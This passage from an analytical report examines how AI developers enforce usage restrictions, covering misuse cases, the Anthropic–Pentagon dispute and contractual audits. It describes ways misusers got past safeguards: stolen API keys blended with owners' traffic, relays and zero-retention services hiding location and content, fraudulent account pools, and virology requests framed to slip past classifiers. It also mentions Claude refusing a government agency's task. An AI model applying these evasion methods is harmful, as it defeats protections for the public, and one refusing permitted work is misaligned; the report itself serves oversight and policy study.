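Some breaches can't be detected from any single conversation. Anthropic found a network of dating apps in which Claude played about three quarters of the people users could meet and sent roughly 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-play app. The deception was in how the apps presented these characters and charged users to talk to them. To find this kind of breach, a developer has to examine the deployer's product as well as its requests, for example by signing up as a customer.

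### Stolen keys and resellers

Some misusers have not agreed to any terms because they use someone else's credentials. In the Azure case, a group allegedly used leaked API keys from several Microsoft customers to make explicit images of celebrities with OpenAI's models. An API key is a code that identifies a customer's software to the servers that run a model. TechRadar's *Microsoft names cybercriminals who created explicit deepfakes* reports that the lawsuit accused the group's members of violating Microsoft's acceptable-use policy and code of conduct as well as US law.

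Microsoft filed the suit under seal in December 2024, and the court unsealed it in mid-January, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*. By the end of February, Microsoft had named four people, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft said in *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) that one of its aims was to deter others.

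Some evidence suggests that the suit worried the group. The Record reports that after Microsoft seized the group's website, members began to blame each other, and some suspects emailed Microsoft to blame others. Others published personal information about Microsoft's lawyers. This account comes from Microsoft, and it doesn't show whether the suit deterred anyone outside the group. A lawsuit that takes months is also too slow to prevent the images that prompted it.

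Criminals were still using stolen keys in 2026. Anthropic describes hackers linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, who used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A politically motivated hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, using software that made the requests blend in with the owners' own.

Know-your-customer checks do not help here, because the account belongs to a genuine customer. Closing the account punishes the victim. A clause requiring customers to protect their keys is more useful than one forbidding another use. The developer could check compliance by searching public code for exposed keys, which is how some criminals find them.

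Resellers cause a different problem, because a ban on the reseller may not reach its customers. In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to look for mutations that made the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. The platform hid its location by using American servers and hid the content with a service that had zero data retention. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm.

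Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform and worked with partners to take down the relays, but the operator was back within days. Its customers continued to reach Claude through partners with zero data retention, and the operator began sending biology requests to other developers' more permissive models. The ban may therefore not have delayed the scientists at all. The model by Clymer and colleagues credits bans only for the time misusers lose, so it would give this ban almost no credit for its effect on the platform's customers.

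The classifier did better, blocking every exchange connected with the original request. But Claude later helped edit the project's research documents, which emphasised that the modified virus had lost functions rather than gained them.

### A model that Meta could not withdraw

Reuters journalists Pomfret and Pang (2024) found a June 2024 paper in which six Chinese researchers described ChatBIT, a version of Meta's Llama 2 they had adapted to answer military questions. The researchers came from three institutions, two of them part of the Chinese military's leading research body. According to GZERO Media, the researchers expected ChatBIT to help with intelligence analysis and command decisions in the future. Llama's acceptable-use policy prohibits military use and espionage.

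Meta replied that any use of its models by China's military was unauthorised and against its policy. TechRadar's *Chinese researchers repurpose Meta's Llama model for military intelligence applications* reports that Meta also called the version in question outdated. ChatBIT may not have been very capable, since the researchers had only about 100,000 military dialogues to train it on. But neither Meta's reply nor the model's age stops the researchers from continuing to use it.

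The journalists could find this breach because the researchers had published it. If the researchers had not, Meta would have had no requests to monitor and no product to test.

### Who notices

Anthropic's 2026 report describes nine influence operations and how each was detected. Anthropic found seven through its own work and two through tips. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary company Wagner, reported an operation that fed pro-Russian stories to a radio station in the Central African Republic. The other tip came from OpenAI, which had seen repeat offenders on its own platform, and led Anthropic to an account producing fake grassroots posts about Kenyan politics.

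The report includes only influence operations that someone found, so seven out of nine does not mean that Anthropic detects 78% of all such operations. The share of outside tips that concerned accounts Anthropic had already banned would be more useful, and it works like the earlier estimate from the overlap between software and user reports. Readers can't calculate this share from the published cases, because a tip about an already banned account would probably not appear as a new case.

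None of the eight cases in the table is known to have started with a report from the police. Most of the breaches that outsiders found had public results, such as a toy, a radio broadcast or a research paper. A private conversation about nerve agents has no public result until somebody uses what they learned. A safety case for catastrophic misuse therefore can't rely on journalists or campaigners to catch what the developer misses, so the developer needs evidence that its own monitoring works.

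That evidence is especially important for deployers. In the Kumma case, the developer's monitoring did not lead to action before the consumer group's tests, even though the deployer sold its product openly and had no reason to hide. One case cannot show how often this happens, but it is enough reason not to assume that a developer will notice what its deployers do.

### Commercial clauses and safety clauses

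Developers might act faster when a breach threatens their business than when it threatens the public. In 2025 Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause that forbids customers from using it to build competing products. Anthropic said OpenAI could still have access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

The case is weak evidence that commercial clauses are enforced faster. Without a date for the start of the disputed use, the delay before enforcement cannot be compared with that in other cases. OpenAI was also a well-known company, so Anthropic did not have to work out who was behind the requests.

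Commercial clauses can also be slow to enforce when the offender hides. Anthropic accuses Alibaba of covertly using Claude's answers to train its own models, and counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic had an obvious commercial reason to stop this. OpenAI, by contrast, closed Dean.Bot within days to enforce rules on campaigning and impersonation. These examples suggest that enforcement depends more on identifying the offender than on the type of clause.

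The two types also overlap. Anthropic objects to this kind of copying partly on safety grounds, because the new model can acquire Claude's abilities without its safeguards.

There are too few cases to settle the question, even with complete dates. If the type of clause made no difference, the OpenAI case would have a one-in-nine chance of being faster than all eight cases in the table. A developer could get a better answer from its own records by comparing how long it took to act after first flagging a breach of each type of clause. The comparison would need to be between similar customers, since a developer may hesitate to cut off a government or a large customer regardless of which clause was breached.

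### Which breaches come to light

Larger collections of cases have the same selection problem. Anthropic studied 832 accounts involved in malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, all of which it had banned, so the study describes only the attackers it caught. The company chose the cases in its September 2026 report because they were notable and new, and warns that they are not typical.

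Long breaches are more likely to be discovered than short ones. If monitoring has a 10% chance of noticing a breach on each day it continues, it will catch 96% of breaches that last 30 days but only 10% of those that last one day. A developer that looked only at the breaches it had caught would think misuse usually lasts weeks, and might decide that a weekly review was frequent enough.

Anthropic found that one person used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The application was on how orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. The classifiers did not block the work because the proposed experiments aimed to weaken the virus. The person was one of more than a dozen customers of a reseller, and the reseller's account exchanged tens of thousands of messages in a few days. An hour of work on a separate account might have gone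 unnoticed.

The bias can also run in the opposite direction, because the record omits ongoing breaches, which may include the longest ones.

### How long a ban holds a misuser back

A safety case that assumes the developer will notice misuse should state how long detection takes and how long a ban keeps the misuser out. Suppose a harmful project needs 90 days of help from a model. The developer detects and bans the misuser after every 21 days of use, about as long as the ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key, and the misuser needs five days to get back in each time. The four bans add 20 days, so the project takes 110 days instead of 90.

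If the developer notices the misuse after three days of use on each account, it bans the misuser 29 times and the project takes 235 days. Many people would give up long before that. But if a reseller replaces banned accounts without its customers losing access, the five-day wait after each ban disappears and faster detection adds no delay.

Other safeguards can limit the harm while a breach goes unnoticed. In May 2026, Anthropic discovered that a researcher in an unsupported region had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals. Classifiers blocked this kind of work on the stronger models, so the researcher had used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these models had given limited help, most of it clerical.

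Even a permanent ban can come too late to stop a project. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The safeguards blocked many but not all of its requests, and the group test-fired a guided rocket in a test that appears to have failed. Before Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had built simulation tools that work without Claude. A developer that counted this as a successful detection would overstate the protection, because the group kept much of what it wanted from Claude.

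## Enforcing use restrictions against valuable customers

Most offenders in the published cases were small firms, anonymous users or thieves, and a developer loses little by cutting them off. A large company or a government can take its business elsewhere, and a government can also punish the developer.

### When enforcement pays

A supplier that cares only about money enforces a term when tolerating the breach would cost it more, on average, than acting:

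*p* × *L* > *R* + *q* × *V*

Here *p* is the chance that a tolerated breach leads to a scandal, lawsuit or accident, and *L* is what that would cost the supplier. *R* is the profit the supplier loses by cutting the customer off, *q* is the chance that the customer retaliates, and *V* is the cost of that retaliation.

Suppose two of Alder's customers commit the same breach. If Alder does nothing, there is a 2% chance of a scandal that would cost it $100 million.

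| | Small customer | Large customer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of tolerating the breach | $2 million | $2 million |
| Profit lost by acting | $20,000 | $30 million |
| Expected cost of retaliation | None | $50 million (a 10% chance of losing $500 million) |
| Total cost of acting | $20,000 | $80 million |
| Alder's choice | Enforce | Tolerate |

Alder would act against the large customer only if the chance of a scandal were above 80%. That may be bad for everyone else. If the 2% risk is instead of an accident that does $10 billion of damage, mostly to strangers, the expected damage is $200 million, and cutting the customer off is well worth $80 million. But Alder would pay for only 1% of the damage, so it still has a financial reason not to act.

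Real suppliers also care about their principles, their staff and what other customers will conclude if a breach goes unpunished. The pattern is still familiar from other industries. Facebook, for example, let some favoured app developers keep access to data that it had closed to other developers.

### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

Publicity can change the calculation by raising *p*. In August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli news outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing a very large number of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft bans the use of its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Earlier that year it had said a review found no evidence of the Israeli military breaking its terms. After the articles appeared, it commissioned a second review, found evidence supporting parts of the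 reporting, and in September switched off some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services.

Microsoft also limited its potential losses by withdrawing only particular services from one unit and continuing its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity. In the inequality, a narrow response like this lowers both *R* and the risk of retaliation.

The case is modest evidence that a supplier will enforce its terms against a military customer once the press has exposed a breach, but poor evidence that the supplier would find the breach itself. Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records during the review and had not read the customer's content. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings off Azure within days of the first article, weeks before Microsoft acted, so enforcement may have done little to limit the surveillance.

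### Exceptions for governments

A developer can avoid having to enforce a term against a government by agreeing to an exception in advance. Meta said that the researchers behind ChatBIT had broken its ban on military use of Llama. Days after this was reported, in November 2024, Meta announced that American defence and national security agencies and their contractors could use the model.

Anthropic has written a separate usage policy for the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. By January 2026 this policy allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

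Anthropic also had few ways to check compliance with the remaining restrictions. Claude Gov, its version for national security users, gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the software cannot block anything. The company cannot read the department's requests or change or shut down a model after delivery. The District Court called the department's usage policy "a purely contractual limit".

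Exceptions can be reasonable, since cyber operations are part of a military's job. But a safety case that cited only the public policy would misdescribe the restrictions on one of the developer's most powerful customers.

### Two prohibitions and a deadline

In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. That autumn it told the company to remove all its usage restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, which banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose a target and launch a strike by itself.

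The District Court gives this account of what followed in 2026:

- On 9 January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth directed officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract through which the department buys AI services.
- On 24 February, he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise the department would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.
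- On 26 February, Amodei publicly refused.
- On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.
- On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.
- On 4 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was negotiating for the department, wrote to Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

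Hegseth had made the designation under two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge its use under each law in a different court. On 26 March the district court in California suspended the measures before it. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation under the other law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing military procurement during a war.

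### Two laws and two rulings

| | District court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Why the department acted, in the court's view | Mainly to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | The designation was unlawful | The designation stands, by two votes to one |

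In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo, in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and argued only that it couldn't trust Anthropic. Lin also thought Hegseth's two threats were inconsistent, because invoking the Defense Production Act would have treated the company as essential to national security.

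In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit applied a broader law, which covers the risk that a supplier will sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training a model to decline certain tasks as manipulation, whatever the supplier's reasons.

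The courts drew opposite conclusions from much the same history. In an extract published in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas inferred that Anthropic's refusal caused the designation, because the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the department acted only when negotiations broke down. Lin attributed the designation to the new public argument, because the usage restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the department praised Claude and gave the company a Top Secret clearance.

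The disagreement matters less for safety cases than for constitutional law. If Katsas is right, the government may exclude a supplier for insisting on a use restriction. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson objected in her dissent that contractors would now have to "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". If Lin is right, the government may not do this under the narrower law, but it did so anyway, and Anthropic had to go to court for relief.

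The dispute is ongoing. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

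### Whether a supplier's limits could fail the military

The department's central argument is that officers who depend on a system during an operation need to know it will work, because a refusal could lead to deaths. If a base used Claude to help track incoming drones and the model declined a request, there might be no time to call the supplier. Michael stated in the litigation that Anthropic's leaders had said in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its prohibitions.

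The D.C. Circuit's majority relied on two kinds of evidence, the first being that Claude had refused tasks requested by government users. One instance involved the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model. The District Court found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem and that nothing in the record showed the agency was dissatisfied.

The second was a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in an overseas operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) summarises the evidence as Anthropic asserting that the operation would violate its terms. According to the district court, an unnamed Anthropic executive questioned the use in a conversation with a software vendor. Michael identified no attempt to stop it, and Amodei told the department before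 the designation that Anthropic had no objection.

Anthropic also based its case partly on reliability. Amodei told the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. If he is right, a promise to stay within the law gives limited protection until the law changes. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

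The department is reasonably concerned that a supplier's judgement could interrupt a lawful operation, and the supplier is reasonably reluctant to sell a product for a task at which it expects the product to fail. Changing suppliers would resolve this conflict, and Lin noted that nobody disputed the department's right to do so. Anthropic went to court over the additional penalties.

According to MeriTalk, Katsas wrote for the D.C. Circuit that because Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", the department reasonably feared that a defence system might "fail to engage". Training a model to refuse a forbidden task makes a use restriction a much stronger risk control, but under this ruling it also gives the government better grounds for excluding the model.

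At least one of Anthropic's two prohibitions had no such technical backing. According to Courthouse News, the company's lawyer told the judges at the May hearing that it was not currently possible to build the ban on lethal autonomous warfare into Claude.

### What rival developers accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department on the day Anthropic's deadline expired. In principles published in July, OpenAI said its contracts do not allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance, for high-stakes automated decisions or "to direct autonomous weapons systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

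These limits sound much like Anthropic's, but the contract language OpenAI published in February was narrower. It allowed all lawful purposes and ruled out independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The department could therefore loosen the limit by changing its own policy, whereas Anthropic's prohibition did not depend on department policy.

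Press reports said that in February xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work. Google reportedly made a similar agreement in April. Its contract reportedly states that the department should not use Google's AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no power to veto lawful operations. If these reports are accurate, Google has a written limit on use but has agreed not to enforce it itself.

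These limits are also hard for anyone outside the government to verify on classified networks. OpenAI said it would provide its models only through the cloud, run its own safety software and involve staff with security clearances. This could let it see more of how its models are used than Anthropic could, but outsiders can't check how much the staff see or what happens when they object. In an internal memo reported by the press, Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater", though he was criticising a competitor that had just won the business his company was losing.

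The department and cloud providers tested each Claude Gov model before use to check whether it performed as the department wanted. Anthropic did not supervise these tests, and would not have learned from them whether officials were using Claude for surveillance that Anthropic had forbidden. A developer in this position has to rely on the customer to report its own breaches.

### The cost of refusing

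Anthropic is the main counterexample to the claim that developers always give way to powerful customers. Its agreement with the department was worth at most $200 million, but the company feared that the full measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even at $2 billion, the feared loss was 10 times the agreement's maximum value. A company that considered only the costs of acting would probably have signed.

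More than 100 business customers immediately contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration. The injunction in March limited the damage. Anthropic says it has since lost billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, but no court has verified this estimate.

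Anthropic was also better able to bear the cost than most companies. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reports that it raised about $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November. A start-up that earned most of its revenue from the department could not have risked the same penalty. Refusing may also have helped Anthropic keep employees who would have left or attract customers who value its principles. The loss of these benefits, had it given in, would have been harder to see than the cost of refusing.

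The refusal had some effect on how the department uses Claude. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported plans to replace Claude on classified systems. Michael said on 20 November that the department was not using Claude for war activities, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But the department had kept using Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, and it can now turn to other developers' models. As with an account ban, a refusal can reduce the risk from one model without preventing the use that its developer objected to.

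The case also differs from enforcement because Anthropic refused to sign new terms, and no court found that the department had broken the old ones. Keeping a prohibition in a contract is easier than discovering a secret breach and cutting off a military customer during an operation.

Anthropic's experience could even discourage other developers from looking for breaches. Michael's memo listed the questioning of Claude's use in a military operation among the reasons the company had become a greater risk. Asking is the main way a developer can learn how a customer uses its model without access to the customer's records.

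### Pressure that can remove several safeguards at once

A use restriction is not an independent protection layer if the customer it is meant to restrain can negotiate it away or punish the supplier for enforcing it. The customer's power then makes misuse more dangerous and the safeguard more likely to fail.

The same customer may be able to weaken other safeguards. A government that obtains looser terms may also get a model that refuses less, classifiers that don't block requests, and monitoring that the developer can't see. A safety case that multiplies the failure probabilities of these safeguards will then underestimate the risk.

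Suppose that enforced terms fail to stop misuse 50% of the time, monitoring 30% and classifiers 10%. If the failures are independent, 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 1.5% of misuse gets past all three. Now suppose that 2% of misuse comes through a customer powerful enough to have all three removed. The share that gets through is then 0.98 × 1.5% + 2% ≈ 3.5%, more than twice the original estimate, even though the safeguards work just as well for everyone else.

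This calculation assumes that the powerful customer puts nothing in their place, but it often does. Security clearances and isolated networks can stop a rogue employee from using a government's model to design a weapon, but they offer no protection if the government itself decides to carry out mass surveillance, because the cleared employees would be following instructions. A safety case should therefore treat misuse by a customer's staff and misuse by the customer as separate risks, and count the customer's own controls only against the first.

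A developer can make its restrictions less vulnerable by having people whose pay does not depend on the sale decide, before a negotiation, which terms no customer may change. It could then show a reviewer every exception it has granted and every large customer it has refused. Anthropic's record with the department is evidence that it was willing to keep two prohibitions under pressure, but not that it could detect a breach of either. It had agreed to give up most of its other prohibitions.

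## How often contractual audit rights are used

A supplier that does not want to rely on customers to report their own breaches can negotiate a right to audit them. This right reduces risk only if the supplier uses it or the customer believes the supplier might. Audit clauses are routine in outsourcing, but many important contracts go years without an audit.

### What an audit clause allows

Suppose a hospital pays a cloud company to store patient records. An audit clause in their contract would typically cover these points.

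- It lists the records, systems and buildings that the hospital may inspect. Other customers' data is normally off limits, and the right may not extend to the cloud company's subcontractors.
- The hospital must give notice, perhaps 30 days, except after a security breach.
- The hospital pays for the audit, unless the auditors find a serious breach.
- The hospital may audit once a year, or more often if there is an incident or a regulator asks for it.
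- The cloud company may offer an independent auditor's report instead of an inspection.

The report is often a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines a service company's controls over security and related matters. A hospital has good reason to accept one, because a cloud company with 10,000 customers could not host 10,000 inspections a year, and an experienced auditor may find more than the hospital's own staff would. But the cloud company chooses and pays the auditor, and the report may not cover what the hospital most wants to know. In the invented chain, an auditor could confirm in a SOC 2 report that Cedar protects its servers without checking whether Cedar's app runs Alder's filter for requests about toxic agents.

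A company may also certify its own compliance, but this is much weaker evidence because it only adds a second promise to the one in the contract. Certifying may prompt a careful company to check its records, but a company that deliberately broke the contract can also certify falsely.

### What European banks report

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, collects a register of their outsourcing contracts every year. The ECB's *Outsourcing register* (2024) analyses data from 109 banks as of the end of 2022. The banks listed 29,022 contracts for critical functions and assessed each one themselves against European guidelines on outsourcing. They rated 3,507 (12%) as non-compliant.

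The ECB found that 1,384 of these non-compliant contracts had a "last audit within 3 years", which leaves 2,123 (about 60%) without a recent audit. Banks had carried out a recent risk assessment for 79% of the same contracts. A bank can assess a risk without visiting the supplier, which may explain part of the difference.

The 60% figure leaves out the 25,515 contracts that banks considered compliant, because the analysis gives no audit figures for them. From the published data, the overall audit rate could be anywhere from 5%, if banks audited none of those contracts, to 93%, if they audited all of them. Nearly two thirds of the critical contracts were also with companies in the bank's own group, and auditing those companies differs from inspecting an outside firm.

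The figures are an even poorer guide to how often an AI developer would audit its deployers. A bank pays the supplier it audits, suffers if the supplier fails, and has a regulator that asks about both the audits and the failures. A developer would be auditing its own paying customers, and the harm from a missed breach might fall on third parties. Facebook was in a similar position with the companies that built apps on its platform.

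### Facebook and Cambridge Analytica

Facebook allowed outside developers to build apps that collected data about their users and, until 2015, those users' friends. Its terms restricted what developers could do with the data, and gave Facebook the right to audit apps and require developers to delete data. The US Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019), filed after an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), alleges that developers generally got access just by ticking a box to accept the terms. An automated tool checked that each app had a working link to a privacy policy, but Facebook did not review the policy itself.

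One of these developers was Aleksandr Kogan, an academic with links to Cambridge University, whose app gave people a personality test. He had promised Facebook that the app was only for research, according to the law firm Bird & Bird. In 2014 the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica wanted data on users' friends. Facebook was closing that data to new apps, so Cambridge Analytica needed someone who already had an app. The first academic it approached refused because of data protection concerns, but Kogan agreed.

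The ICO, the British data protection regulator, describes how the data was collected in *Investigation into the use of data analytics in political campaigns* (2018). Cambridge Analytica's staff helped Kogan set up a company, and a survey firm paid people less than a dollar each to use the app. About 320,000 people took the test. Facebook estimated that this gave the app access to the data of about 87 million people, nearly all of whom had never used it.

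Facebook did not check whether Kogan was keeping his promise, and it had no system of periodic app audits that might have prompted a check. It also did not compare the app's terms with its own policy. Reading the terms would have taken little effort and might have raised questions, because Kogan had rewritten them after signing a contract with Cambridge Analytica. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that Facebook could not produce a copy of the app's privacy policy when investigators later asked for it.

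In December 2015, two years after the app's launch, the Guardian reported on its data collection. Facebook cut off the app and asked Cambridge Analytica to delete the data and anything derived from it. According to a document from the OAIC, the Australian privacy regulator, Facebook then obtained certifications of deletion from Kogan, his company and others, including Cambridge Analytica's parent company.

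The ICO searched Cambridge Analytica's premises under a warrant in March 2018. Employees confirmed that the company had made some effort to delete the data at various points, most recently just after the ICO announced its investigation. Some models built from the data may have survived. The ICO concluded that the company had failed to delete all the data promptly, despite its assurances. In October 2018, Facebook still hoped to get access to the company's servers to audit the data, according to Good Morning America.

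An audit right over app developers might not have been enough by then, because Cambridge Analytica had received the data from Kogan's company, not Facebook. To inspect everyone who held the data, Facebook would have needed Kogan to obtain the same right from anyone he shared it with. An earlier audit of his company could have found its contract with Cambridge Analytica, but one limited to how the app worked could have missed it.

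### How money affected Facebook's checks

In September 2013, according to the complaint, Facebook audited a set of apps to decide whether to withdraw their access to its data. One had made more than 450 million requests for data in 30 days, about 33 for each monthly user. An employee commented that "we are giving out a lot here for no obvious reason". A month later, senior managers noted that apps were widely misusing their access to friends' data. Most existing apps kept that access until April 2015.

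The complaint alleges that money influenced what Facebook did about such apps. In 2013 Facebook considered asking developers who spent more than $250,000 on mobile adverts to confirm that they needed the data, and ending access for those who spent less. This would have been a poor way to reduce risk, because an app's advertising budget is not a good guide to how it handles personal data. It would also have relied on the most valuable developers to vouch for their own need for the data.

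The complaint alleges more generally that the speed and severity of Facebook's penalties depended partly on how much a developer was worth to the company. A supplier that weighs lost profit against the consequences of tolerating a breach would be expected to act this way. Facebook settled the case, so no court tested the allegations. It also agreed to pay the ICO's £500,000 fine, the maximum under the old law, without admitting liability (Hunton, *UK ICO Imposes Maximum Fine on Facebook for Compromising User Data*).

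### Why companies leave the right unused

Audits are expensive. The banks in the ECB's data averaged 98 critical contracts with outside providers. If each audit cost €30,000, auditing them all annually would cost the average bank €2.9 million a year. The bank with the most such contracts had 1,512 and would pay about €45 million.

The auditor also needs to understand what it is inspecting. A hospital may have nobody who can judge a cloud company's security. An AI developer reviewing how a deployer handles suspicious biology requests needs a biologist as well as a software engineer.

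Bargaining power also affects whether audit rights are used. Banks described 5% of their critical outside contracts as impossible to replace with another provider, and 20% as impossible to bring back in-house. A provider that is hard to replace can resist an inspection without much fear of losing the customer. An AI developer that wants to inspect its deployers risks losing them, because a deployer that dislikes inspections may switch to a rival's model.

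Finally, a company may prefer not to know whether its customers follow the rules. If Alder finds that a large deployer has no filter, it has to either give up revenue or keep serving a customer it knows is breaking the rules. If an accident followed, the audit report would be evidence against Alder.

Courts and regulators can weaken this incentive by holding companies responsible for breaches they should have looked for. Canada's Federal Court of Appeal ruled that Facebook could rely on developers to honour their contracts, "but only to a point". Because Facebook knew that bad actors might be using the platform, it should have done more to monitor compliance, according to Bennett Jones' *Privacy Goes to the Top Court* (2026). The Canadian legal clinic CIPPIC (2026) reports that the Supreme Court of Canada heard Facebook's appeal in March 2026 and reserved judgment. Bird & Bird similarly concluded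 from the ICO's fine that terms nobody enforces are no better than no terms.

A company may have a good reason not to use its audit rights. If Alder can test Cedar's filter by sending forbidden requests from an ordinary account, it may learn more than it would from an audit visit, and at a lower cost.

### Pooled and mandatory audits

In a pooled audit, several customers send one team to inspect a shared supplier. This suits banks because 20 providers receive about half of what banks spend on critical outsourcing contracts. If 40 banks split the cost of a €200,000 inspection of one cloud company equally, each would pay €5,000, and the company would host one visit instead of 40. The banks could also afford better specialists than most of them would hire alone.

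AI developers could do the same with deployers that use several companies' models. The developers would first have to agree on what to inspect, which could be difficult because their usage policies differ so much. A shared checklist might cover only the most dangerous uses, such as weapons and cyberattacks.

A legal duty to audit removes the choice to skip the audit, but the auditor may still miss what matters. A 2012 settlement with the FTC required Facebook to get an independent assessment of its privacy controls every two years. The assessment reports included Facebook's claim that it had controls to detect serious misuse by developers. According to the complaint, Facebook never told the assessor that a developer's financial value affected enforcement. An assessor who chose a sample of known breaches and compared the penalties might have noticed this without being told.

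The 2019 settlement requires Facebook to enforce its terms according to the severity of the violation, regardless of financial benefit (FTC, 2019). Facebook must also cut off developers who fail to certify their compliance or to justify their need for particular data, but someone like Kogan could still sign a false certification.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks and other financial firms since January 2025, requires contracts for critical computer services to include rights of inspection and audit. Firms must decide in advance how often to use these rights, based on risk. The act also gives supervisors oversight of the most critical technology providers (A&O Shearman, *Outsourcing on the rise*), and supervisors can question a provider without risking the loss of a contract. The ECB's figures describe contracts from before the act applied, so they cannot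 show whether the act has led to more audits.

### Auditing Alder's chain

Alder has no contract with Cedar, so it can inspect Cedar only if Birch's contract with Cedar gives Alder that right. Access to Cedar's records would let Alder check several of the conditions its safety case depends on.

| What Alder wants to know | What it could inspect at Cedar | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the ban reaches business clients | A random sample of signed contracts | Clients that never tell their employees |
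| Whether the filter is running | Settings, change history and logs | A filter that Cedar switches off after the audit |
| Whether Cedar knows its clients | Identity checks on recent clients | Clients that lied convincingly |
| Whether Cedar acts on misuse | Complaints and flagged requests, with the dates of any response | Misuse that nobody noticed |

Alder would need several months of logs to check the filter, because with 30 days' notice Cedar could switch it on just before the visit.

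Suppose that Alder's model reaches 1,000 deployers and that 100 of them do not run the filter. Alder audits one deployer in a hundred each year, chosen at random, and an audit finds a missing filter 70% of the time. On average, the ten audits will include one deployer without the filter, and Alder will find 0.7 such deployers a year, leaving more than 99 of the 100 still operating without it. Each of the 100 has a 0.7% chance of being caught in a given year, so catching any particular one would take 143 years on average.

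The table shows how this changes if Alder audits more often. The last column assumes that a deployer saves $50,000 a year by leaving out the filter. For that saving not to be worthwhile, the deployer would have to expect to lose at least the amount shown if caught.

| Deployers audited each year | Chance of being caught within a year | Chance within three years | Loss needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
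| 1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | $7.1 million |
| 10% | 7% | 20% | $714,000 |
| 50% | 35% | 73% | $143,000 |
| 100% | 70% | 97% | $71,000 |

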